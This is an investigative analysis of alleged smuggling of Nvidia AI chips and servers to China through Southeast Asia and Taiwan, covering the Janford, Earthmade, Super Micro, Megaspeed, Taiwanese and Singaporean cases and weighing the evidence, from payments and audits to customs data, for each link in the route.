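Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that, despite its name, never took part in a property deal. They allegedly used it to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors also charged Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied chips, and Jing Chen, who was living in Tampa on a student visa.

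The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

The 400 chips that allegedly arrived provide a modest amount of computing power. An A100 scores about 5,000 on total processing performance, so the 400 chips equal about 126 H100s, or 16 eight-chip servers. Hao Global's estimated 2,200 chips would have about 17 times as much computing power by this measure.

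The department doesn't give a price for the A100s. It alleges that the group received more than $3.89 million by wire from China, but that money funded the whole scheme, including the two exports that failed, so we can't use it to work out what the chips cost. The transfers do help to show who was paying. A property company with no property business would have had trouble explaining several million dollars from China, even if its other papers looked normal.

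Those other papers allegedly included fake contracts and false statements about where the chips were going. The announcement doesn't name the declared buyer or identify a document showing that the A100s left Malaysia or Thailand for China. Prosecutors may have one. Without it, the payments support the claim that the customer was Chinese but are weaker evidence that all 400 chips reached China.

The stopped shipments are easier to document because agents who intercept a chip can inspect it and read its serial number. The government is seeking to confiscate the 50 H200s and Hao Global's boards in Atlanta. Investigators know much less about the chips that got through, which matter more for China's computing capacity.

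All four defendants face a conspiracy charge. Ho also faces four counts of violating export law, Raymond two, and Li and Chen one each. Prosecutors apparently don't claim to have evidence linking every defendant to every shipment. SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Li allegedly boasted that his father had done similar work for the Chinese Communist Party, but a boast is poor evidence about the father.

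### Earthmade Computer

Earthmade is the largest of the four cases and the least like a shell company. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found that its website offers a range of Super Micro servers, one Dell server and several Nvidia products. A supplier that checked whether Earthmade was a real computer business would probably have concluded that it was. Prosecutors haven't named the maker of the servers in the case.

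Agents arrested the owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. He allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Exports to those two countries did not need a licence at the time. According to the indictment, he and his partners gave US manufacturers false documents that named permitted users and destinations.

*San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (MyNewsLA, 2026) describes one order. In January 2024, Lui allegedly sent a US manufacturer a purchase order for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million. He and a partner had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. In March, one of the alleged conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

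This email is unusually good evidence. It concerns the same number of servers as the purchase order and describes the journey from Malaysia to China, which is missing from the public accounts of most other shipments. Someone in the alleged scheme wrote it, so prosecutors don't have to rely on inferences from the payments. A defence lawyer could still ask how the sender knew and whether the statement was true. It is unclear from the reports why anyone would tell an official this, though the email may have been a reply to questions from the Malaysian government.

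Payment records would have been less useful here than in the ALX case. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies involved in the shipments between January and October 2024. Investigators who only compared the payer's country with the declared destination might have taken this for an ordinary sale to Malaysia. They would have needed the Malaysian companies' own bank records to learn whether the money came from China.

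The 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. At that price, the alleged $300 million would buy almost 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips with eight in each server. This estimate is rough because the order may not be typical. The order makes up only 2.5% of the alleged total, and the public reports don't describe how investigators traced the rest.

The user's identity is also uncertain. An FBI official alleges in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) that Lui sold the technology to "the Chinese government". The reported passage of the indictment about the 27 servers mentions only a buyer based in China. The official may know more than is in the published charges, but he doesn't name a ministry, laboratory or data centre.

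### An order from Thailand

In another case, prosecutors charge Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle and to violate the export controls. In October 2023, English allegedly claimed to represent a company in Thailand and ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million from a California manufacturer. Of these, 600 contained controlled chips. According to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*, he signed certifications that the equipment was not for China. The signature alone doesn't prove that English knew this was false. The $170 million is the value of the order and doesn't show how much hardware reached China.

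### Documented and inferred links

The table counts a link as documented if the public accounts mention a particular record, object or witness for it. Prosecutors may have more evidence than they have described. All the entries except Hao Global's are allegations.

| Case | Documented links | Inferred or only asserted | Final user in China named? | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Order from the supplier; money from China; mislabelled boards in Atlanta | Which chips reached which buyer | Only a company that sought many of the ring's chips | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
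| Gong and Yuan | Relabelling, seen by an agent and described by a worker | Number of chips; delivery in China | As above | Not guilty pleas; trial postponed in June 2026 |
| ALX Solutions | 21 or more shipments to forwarders; money from China and Hong Kong; messages about the route | Arrival of each shipment in China | No | Charged, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | Money from China; 50 H200s that the government wants to confiscate | Onward journey of the 400 A100s | No | Charged, November 2025 |
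| Earthmade | Order, packing list and email for 27 servers; $176 million from Malaysia | Onward journey of the other servers | No; an FBI official alleges the Chinese government | Charged, October 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Order for 750 servers; signed certifications | Intended delivery to China | No | Charged |

The American part of each route is the best documented. The evidence for the journey from Southeast Asia to China is usually payments or messages. Hsu's plea confirms that journey for his scheme in general, and the email about the 27 servers may confirm it for one Earthmade order. No public record from these cases shows a particular chip running in a particular Chinese data centre.

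A prosecutor doesn't need to identify the end user. The offence is sending the chips to China without a licence, or conspiring to do so, regardless of which Chinese company uses them. Once investigators can prove the destination and what the exporter knew, they have little legal reason to spend another year looking for the user. Someone trying to find out which Chinese companies have the chips would want to keep looking.

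Some of these cases may have advanced since the last confirmed step. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a round-up from 1 December, mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't identify the case the ruling came from. One of the judgments may be Hsu's, since the court had set his sentencing for 18 February. The ruling could matter more, because a prosecution that depends on a seized phone or one witness may fail if that evidence is excluded.

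### Adding up the cases

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up the sums alleged in four cases, apparently $3.89 million for Janford, $160 million for Hao Global, $300 million for Earthmade and $510 million for the much larger Super Micro case. These figures measure different things. The Janford figure is money received, not the value of the chips, and most of Hao Global's $160 million is for chips that never reached China.

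If we use the $50 million that investigators think got through for Hao Global, the total falls to about $864 million. That total still includes the wrong kind of figure for Janford and leaves out ALX. More than 90% of it rests on charges that prosecutors have yet to prove at trial, mainly those against Earthmade and in the Super Micro case.

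## What did the records show in the Super Micro case?

Prosecutors allege that two people inside Super Micro, a Californian server builder, helped a buyer get past the company's checks. Super Micro sold the buyer, a Southeast Asian company, about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, roughly eight times the alleged total for Earthmade. In March 2026 a grand jury in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The broker has since pleaded guilty, but prosecutors have yet to prove their claims against the other two.

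### The alleged scheme

The co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, ran business development at Super Micro and sat on its board. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, he and the Taiwan manager, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, worked with brokers whose customers were in China. The two men allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Prosecutors describe one of the brokers, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, as a "fixer".

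Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, and nobody had a licence to export them to China.

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) quotes unnamed people who say that Company-1 is a Bangkok company called OBON and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

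### Timeline

Most of the dates below come from Bloomberg's account of the indictment. The start date is from AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), and the 2024 sales figure is from CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The scheme allegedly begins |
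| April to June 2024 | Company-1 brings in $99.7 million and ranks as Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer |
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits Company-1 and pauses shipments to it |
| April 2025 | Super Micro's compliance team pauses shipments again but soon lifts the hold |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly go to China |
| August 2025 | Super Micro audits Company-1 again; several days later, BIS requests a hold on all shipments to it |
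| December 2025 | The Commerce Department inspects servers at a Company-1 warehouse |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors publish the indictment, and agents arrest Liaw and Sun |
| October 2026 | Sun pleads guilty |

The $510 million passed through in roughly three weeks and is about five times what Company-1 had spent in a whole quarter a year earlier. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required permits for chip sales to Thailand from mid-May. If Company-1 is in Thailand, that deadline would explain the hurry, but an honest Thai buyer would also have wanted to order before it, so the timing alone is weak evidence of smuggling.

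### How much went to China

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. The Department of Justice alleges that "massive quantities" of these servers went to China, but gives a figure only for the three weeks in spring 2025. News reports nonetheless often describe the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, also writes of $2.5 billion in diverted chips.

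Some of the rest may have stayed in Southeast Asia lawfully. A person familiar with Siam AI, a Thai cloud company, told Bloomberg that OBON was one of the company's suppliers. Siam AI says it imports chips for its own use and had no part in any smuggling.

The number of servers is also uncertain. If each cost $300,000 to $500,000, a rough range for eight-chip machines of these types, $510 million would buy 1,000 to 1,700 servers, and $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 to 8,300. In the Department of Justice's announcement, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers", which looks too low. The same official refers to "significant quantities" in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

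### Comparing orders with capacity

Orders this large can be checked against buildings and power supplies. At about ten kilowatts per server, the machines from those three weeks would need 10 to 17 megawatts, not counting cooling. All of Company-1's purchases would need 50 to 83 megawatts. In May 2024, OBON announced plans to put Nvidia servers in a Bangkok data centre that Bloomberg describes as small.

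Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Someone evidently expected Super Micro to ask where the servers would go. A lease is easy to check, because the landlord should have a copy and can confirm whether the tenant moved in. Electricity bills are better evidence, because a data centre full of working AI servers uses far more power than an empty one or a warehouse full of boxes.

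A mismatch between orders and capacity doesn't prove diversion. Company-1 could have been planning new buildings or reselling servers to other local companies. In either case, it could have shown construction contracts or named its customers, and a supplier could reasonably have held back the next delivery until it did.

Super Micro's compliance team noticed the unusual growth and paused shipments twice before the August 2025 audit. The defendants allegedly pressed team members to release servers and used encrypted messaging apps to draft false answers to the team's questions. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

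By contrast, compliance checks stopped the 750-server order that prosecutors attribute to Zheng, Kelly and English. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. As far as is publicly known, the three had nobody inside the supplier. A company's own checks are much weaker when a board member wants the sale to go ahead, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company repeat them.

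### The August 2025 audit

When Super Micro's auditors visited Company-1 in August 2025, its warehouses allegedly contained non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The Department of Justice says the defendants used thousands of these replicas in the scheme. Company-1 also allegedly paid for one auditor's off-site entertainment during the visit.

Super Micro's own audit counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, the only outlet to report the number. The article's summary refers to "an inspection involving 2,107 servers", which readers could easily mistake for the Commerce Department's inspection in December, four months after the audit.

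At the prices above, 2,107 servers would have cost between about $630 million and $1.05 billion. Even if all of them had been real, the count would have covered only about a quarter to two-fifths of what Company-1 bought, leaving several thousand servers unaccounted for. Those may have been at other sites, or Super Micro may have set out to check only some of the orders.

The count of 2,107 also allows a rough estimate of how much was diverted. If every machine counted was a replica standing in for a server in China, the diverted servers were worth well over the $510 million that prosecutors specify. But some of the machines may have been genuine.

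### What labels and counts can prove

A count shows how many objects in a room look like the right machines. Checking the serial numbers on their labels against the manufacturer's list is better, because it would expose an unrelated set of machines. But someone can move a label from one object to another, as Sun and another broker allegedly did before the December inspection. If the labels carry the right numbers, every entry on the auditor's list will match, and adding more serial numbers to the list won't reveal the swap.

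Switching the machines on would have been much more effective, since the replicas didn't work, and it would have taken little time. If half of the 2,107 servers had been replicas, an auditor who tried to start five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one replica. If all of them were replicas, testing one would have been enough. The auditor has to choose the machines rather than accept five that the customer has unpacked.

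Even a working server can show a false serial number. Business Standard, citing The Information's 2024 report, wrote that some smugglers had altered the serial numbers in the servers' operating systems. An inspector who suspects this can ask for the cryptographic proof of identity that Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

The boxes alone were a warning sign. A server that costs $300,000 or more loses value as newer chips come out, and it earns nothing in a warehouse. A buyer might store a few hundred for some weeks while it waits for a building to be finished, but storing thousands for months while ordering more is strange behavior for a cloud company.

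BIS requested its hold several days after the August audit, so the count evidently didn't reassure the agency. The hold was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026.

### The December 2025 inspection

The Commerce Department's visit was a post-shipment verification, in which officials check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Some of the replicas from August were allegedly used again for this visit. EconoTimes reports that a recording from 18 December, the day before the inspection, shows Sun and others preparing them. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered an official's questions.

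The recording is strong evidence of an attempt to deceive the inspectors, because people with working servers in the warehouse wouldn't need to relabel replicas. It can't show where the real servers were. They could in principle have been in another warehouse in the same city, so prosecutors need other evidence that they reached China.

### Genuine invoices in a false chain

Most of the paperwork was probably accurate. Company-1 ordered the servers, Super Micro delivered them, and payments passed through banks in New York, so the purchase orders, invoices and transfers should match in both companies' books. The waybills for the shipments to Taiwan and on to Company-1 could also be accurate, since the servers did travel that way.

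The records said that Company-1 would use the servers itself, but it allegedly passed them on. Super Micro and Company-1 were both real companies, and investigators who compared their records would have found that they agreed on every sale between them. The scheme allegedly worked by leaving the later transfer out of the records, so there was no false customer whose own books could expose the lie.

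Investigators can instead look for the records that Company-1 would have produced if it had kept the servers, such as electricity bills, income from customers who rented the computing power, and repair claims. Its purchases would have contained between 40,000 and 67,000 chips. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, between 180 and 300 running chips would need replacing each year. A customer of that size that almost never reported a fault would be worth visiting. Nvidia told CRN that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so their owners have little reason to contact it openly.

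As with Earthmade's Malaysian customers, the transfers into Company-1's own account might be even more revealing, but published reports on the case don't describe them.

Bloomberg found one set of outside records that fits the story. A commercial trade database shows that OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause, climbed in April and May 2025, and slowed again before the August audit. This supports the claim that OBON is Company-1 and helps to confirm that the servers arrived, but it doesn't show that they left.

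### The messages

The defendants' own messages seem to be the strongest evidence for the servers' last journey, into China. Prosecutors allege that the three men used encrypted apps to discuss with the brokers and Company-1 executives how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide this from Super Micro's compliance team and US authorities. If the messages are authentic and that detailed, they connect the orders to deliveries missing from the invoices. They may also identify the recipients, although the published summaries name none.

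The logistics company's files could independently confirm the messages, because someone had to book freight for the servers and give an address. Prosecutors may already have these files, but their announcements mention only the repacking.

### The state of the case in December 2026

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing on 8 September 2027. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. He dealt with the brokers and may know who received the servers. His plea is good evidence that a conspiracy existed, but prosecutors still have to prove that Liaw took part. A defence lawyer will point out that Sun hopes for a shorter sentence.

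Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). In *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, Patel (2026) reported in October that the court had moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro for material that might matter to his defence. EconoTimes has since given 3 May 2027 as Liaw's court date, so the trial may have been delayed again.

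US prosecutors consider Chang a fugitive. He lives in Taiwan, where prosecutors have brought their own server-smuggling case. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chang has not appeared in court, so Bloomberg's statement in May that he had pleaded not guilty seems to be a mistake.

Super Micro is not a defendant. In an open letter (Supermicro, 2026), chief executive Charles Liang called the company a victim of schemes that had deceived its compliance team and federal authorities. The company has cut ties with all three men, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was cooperating with investigators.

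The alleged pressure on the compliance team fits that account, since no one would have needed to deceive or pressure staff who were in on the plan. But Liaw was himself a senior leader at the time, and US law can hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit at work partly for its benefit. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro of any crime.

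## How far do customs data, public tenders and foreign cases carry the trace?

The Super Micro indictment seems to rely mainly on messages as evidence of the servers' last journey, into China, and most of the other American cases have the same weakness. Some Asian records cover that journey directly. Customs agencies in several countries release or sell data on individual shipments, and Chinese universities and military units publish much of what they buy. Taiwan and Singapore have also brought cases, with records that US investigators can't demand.

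### Shipments that openly name China

In a study published in September, C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Southeast Asian trade data, Chinese government procurement records and corporate data. In the trade data, it found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million.

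Customs codes are too broad to distinguish an H100 from a permitted chip, so analysts usually search the goods descriptions for model names. They can then look up the exporter and the recipient in company registers.

The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would come to about 450 chips, or more if many were older A100s. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an open-source investigation group, had earlier found six shipments of A100s and H100s in export data, worth $642,060 and bound for two Chinese companies, including Suzhou Etron Technologies. C4ADS may have counted some of the same shipments, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

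An exporter in Vietnam may run a bigger risk by lying on a customs form than by writing a banned chip's name and a Chinese address on it, because Vietnamese customs officers enforce Vietnamese law. The customs data is therefore useful for tracing the journey that American export filings miss, but it mostly identifies traders who saw no need to hide. Hao Global's boards left their supplier labelled as "adapters", so a search for "H100" would not have found them.

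A customs description shows only what the exporter declared. The box may have held something else, or a faulty chip going back for repair. The data is more convincing when it covers both a middleman's imports and exports. In an earlier investigation with The New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with restricted chips from Taiwan, and trade records indicated that it was also exporting similar hardware. An analyst can check one flow against the other without visiting the warehouse.

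### What Chinese buyers publish

Public bodies in China must announce large purchases. The notices usually name the buyer and the winning supplier, and some include a parts list. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers bundled them into multimillion-dollar contracts with companies that C4ADS describes as uncredentialed. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

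Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers. But the contracts name the final user, which the public papers in the American cases hardly ever do.

An A100 that a university bought in 2025 may have entered China before the export controls began in October 2022 and then sat in a dealer's stock. An H100 is much harder to explain this way, because Nvidia had barely begun to ship it when the controls started.

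A tender, unlike a contract, shows only what the buyer wanted. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies around them. According to The Wire China, military units and academies asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800. Some of the tenders may have failed, and many of the requests may have been for lawful purchases, since the period starts three years before the controls and Nvidia could sell the A800 to China until October 2023.

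The supplier's name is probably the most useful detail in a contract. An investigator can look up the supplier's owners, check whether they also own other bidders, and search for all these companies in the trade data. If one of them imported servers from Vietnam a month before it won a university contract, the two records may describe the same servers. But neither kind of record usually includes serial numbers, so the investigator has to match them by date and quantity. C4ADS treats the shipments and the university purchases as separate pathways, but some of the 56 chips could have arrived in the 50 shipments.

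Tax records can reveal larger quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report on invoices from China's State Taxation Administration. The invoices show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for about $92 million. At eight chips each, that would be nearly 2,500 chips, more than forty times as many as C4ADS found in the contracts. It is uncertain which chips the servers contained, but every chip option for these servers needed a US licence at the time.

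The price of about $300,000 per server fits machines of this type, and a company has little reason to invent a sale that it must report to the tax office. However, the seller owned the buyer, so the two aren't independent. The invoices also start with a sale inside China, so they don't show who brought the servers there.

C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and the procurement records cover only about six months. Publicity may make these sources worse, because a procurement office that reads about itself in a foreign report can stop naming the chip.

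### Megaspeed's 136,000 processors

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming business, 7Road, in 2023. It rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to customers including Alibaba. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* summarises a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation that used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. The records show that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 processors.

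Nvidia sent staff to count the hardware on site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's figure of servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". That is 50,000 fewer processors than were imported, a shortfall of 37%.

The import figure is plausible, since it implies about $34,000 per processor, a reasonable price for a chip and its share of a server. But the published numbers aren't quite consistent. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200, so at most 68,000 were older chips. Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells. If so, they could have catalogued at most about 75,000 processors, not 86,000, and the gap between imports and catalogued processors would be over 60,000.

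The 50,000 figure is rough. The two observations may come from different visits, and they may use different units, since customs forms list servers, boards or whole racks, which someone has to convert into a number of processors.

Several things could explain the gap, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The chips are in storage | A warehouse count in which inspectors switch on machines and read their serial numbers |
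| They are at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, or they arrived after the visit | Delivery notes, leases and a later count |
| Megaspeed resold them lawfully outside China | The buyer's own purchase and intake records |
| The data counts some of them twice, once on entering Malaysia and again on entering Indonesia | Serial numbers or matching shipments in the two countries' declarations |
| Someone sent them to China | Export declarations, waybills, messages, or the chips themselves |

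Some servers may have been counted twice, because Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary supplied data centres in both countries. A server that went through Malaysia to Indonesia would appear as an import twice unless the compilers removed the duplicate. Double counting could explain some of the 50,000, but seems unlikely to explain them all. Late arrivals could explain a few more, since a batch of Blackwells reached Megaspeed in November 2025.

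Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 among alleged diversions, but in its model the number that went to China can be as low as zero, because investigative reporting is weaker evidence than an indictment.

### What Nvidia and Megaspeed say

In October 2025, Nvidia said its staff had visited Megaspeed again and found "a small commercial cloud", according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. In mid-November it said the visits had confirmed the chips were where they were supposed to be. By mid-December it was making the slightly weaker claim that it had identified "substantially" all of the products, and it planned another visit. An Nvidia official said staff had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stock there matched the missing quantity.

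Those statements look odd beside the US government's later disclosure that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). A supplier may do this as a precaution, so the listing doesn't show that Nvidia believed the chips had been diverted. Still, it is unclear how another batch arrived five months later. A server builder may have been filling an old order, or Megaspeed may have bought from a reseller.

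Nvidia isn't an independent auditor either, since it earned money from the sales. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. This adds no new link to the trace, but it is a reason not to rely on the count of 86,000 alone.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census would be far more useful if it listed serial numbers rather than only a total. Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. If those records also include serial numbers, officials can compare them with the census to identify which machines are missing.

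Outsiders could also test the census with a small random sample. If 37% of the machines on a complete sales list really are gone, an inspector who asks to see ten machines picked at random from the list has about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing.

US authorities have had the case since 2024. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive US goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any took place. Nobody has announced charges against the company. Prosecutors may still be gathering evidence, or they may have found it difficult to turn a large gap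 into a case against a particular person.

Some of the other evidence against Megaspeed is suggestive at best. In 2024 the company told investors, in Mandarin slides, that it had built the largest cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner "in a specific area". Investigators later found a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia chips near a site in Shanghai. The advertisements suggest that such chips were in use, but don't show where they came from. Megaspeed also made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, but the approaching AI Diffusion Rule could explain the hurry, as it could for Company-1 in the Super Micro case.

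### Who owns the buyer

Megaspeed's ownership may matter more than the location of its chips. If its ultimate parent is in China, the 2023 rule treats it as a Chinese buyer, and its imports of controlled chips needed a licence even if all of them are still in Malaysia or Indonesia. The violation would then cover billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and investigators could prove it without tracing any servers.

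C4ADS used corporate data to study Megaspeed's ownership and describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed is owned and run entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. These statements could both be accurate, because a shareholder listed in a company register may hold shares for somebody else. Investigators would probably need loan agreements, bank records and messages about who makes the decisions to find out who controls Megaspeed.

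The supplier's ownership is clearer. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used records from ImportGenius, a commercial trade database, to show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that the US had sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. Epoch AI names Aivres as one of Megaspeed's suppliers, and the OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026) describes Aivres as the renamed US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker blacklisted in 2023.

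A sale from Nvidia to a company in the United States is not an export, so a Chinese-owned American firm could buy chips there and then ship them to a country where no export licence was required. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. These deals give investigators more customers to check, but they don't show that the chips reached China.

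The New York Times' figure of nearly $2 billion is less than half Bloomberg's $4.6 billion, although the two reports came out two months apart. Bloomberg's figure includes Indonesian imports, which probably explains part of the difference. Databases also vary in how much of a country's trade they capture, so a low total from one is poor evidence that a company bought little.

### Taiwan

In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over alleged illegal exports to China of servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the B200. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes the alleged scheme, based on a Digitimes report on the indictment.

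Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells these servers only to approved buyers, who must sign an agreement not to re-export them or sell them to customers in China. An order for eight or more also triggers a site inspection. Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese trading firm, allegedly got approved and ordered 130 servers, which it said it would use itself in Taiwan. A Super Micro distributor, Albatron Technology, placed the order on its behalf. According to the report, this arrangement kept Super Micro from examining the buyer properly.

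If each server had eight chips, the order was for 1,040 B300s. Even at the B200's rate of 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 2,400 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the estimated 2,200 chips that Hao Global got into China.

In the Taiwanese case, as in the one against Super Micro's co-founder, a real local company allegedly posed as the end user. But here Super Micro's subsidiary sold the servers in Taiwan, where many of them are also built. Servers built and sold there never appear in US export filings, and Taiwanese customs has the declaration for the only border they cross. Taiwan also has its own permits for exporting strategic technology, so its prosecutors can bring an export case without proving a breach of US law.

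Prosecutors in Keelung can search the trading firm and the distributor, seize phones and question employees under Taiwanese law. US investigators could ask Super Micro for the end-user agreement and the sales record, since its parent company is in California. They would need Taiwan's help to get the distributor's correspondence with its customer or the customer's bank records.

### Singapore

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025. They allegedly lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines, which then went to Malaysia. According to Fortune, the investigation began with an anonymous tip, not a request from another country. The minister responsible, K. Shanmugam, said the investigation was separate from US export controls, and he didn't link the case to any Chinese buyer.

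The offence charged affects how much a trial can establish. Singapore's courts don't try people for breaking American export rules. In a fraud case, prosecutors have to show that the accused deceived a supplier, and a false end-user statement could be enough. They don't have to prove where the servers went after Malaysia. A conviction would therefore be good evidence that the accused made a false promise to the supplier, but it might not show where the servers ended up.

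Even the number of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI attributes about 5,600 H100s, worth $140 million, to one of the three defendants, Li Ming. That is exactly $25,000 per chip, so the count was apparently calculated from the dollar value. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, $140 million would buy only about 3,700 chips.

In November 2026 Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). If each server held eight chips, the total would be over 7,300, making the case several times larger than the Hao Global case.

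Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed too, but only for breaches of its own laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had taken in Alice Huang but released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). This is some evidence in her favour under Singaporean law, but it doesn't settle whether she or the company broke American law.

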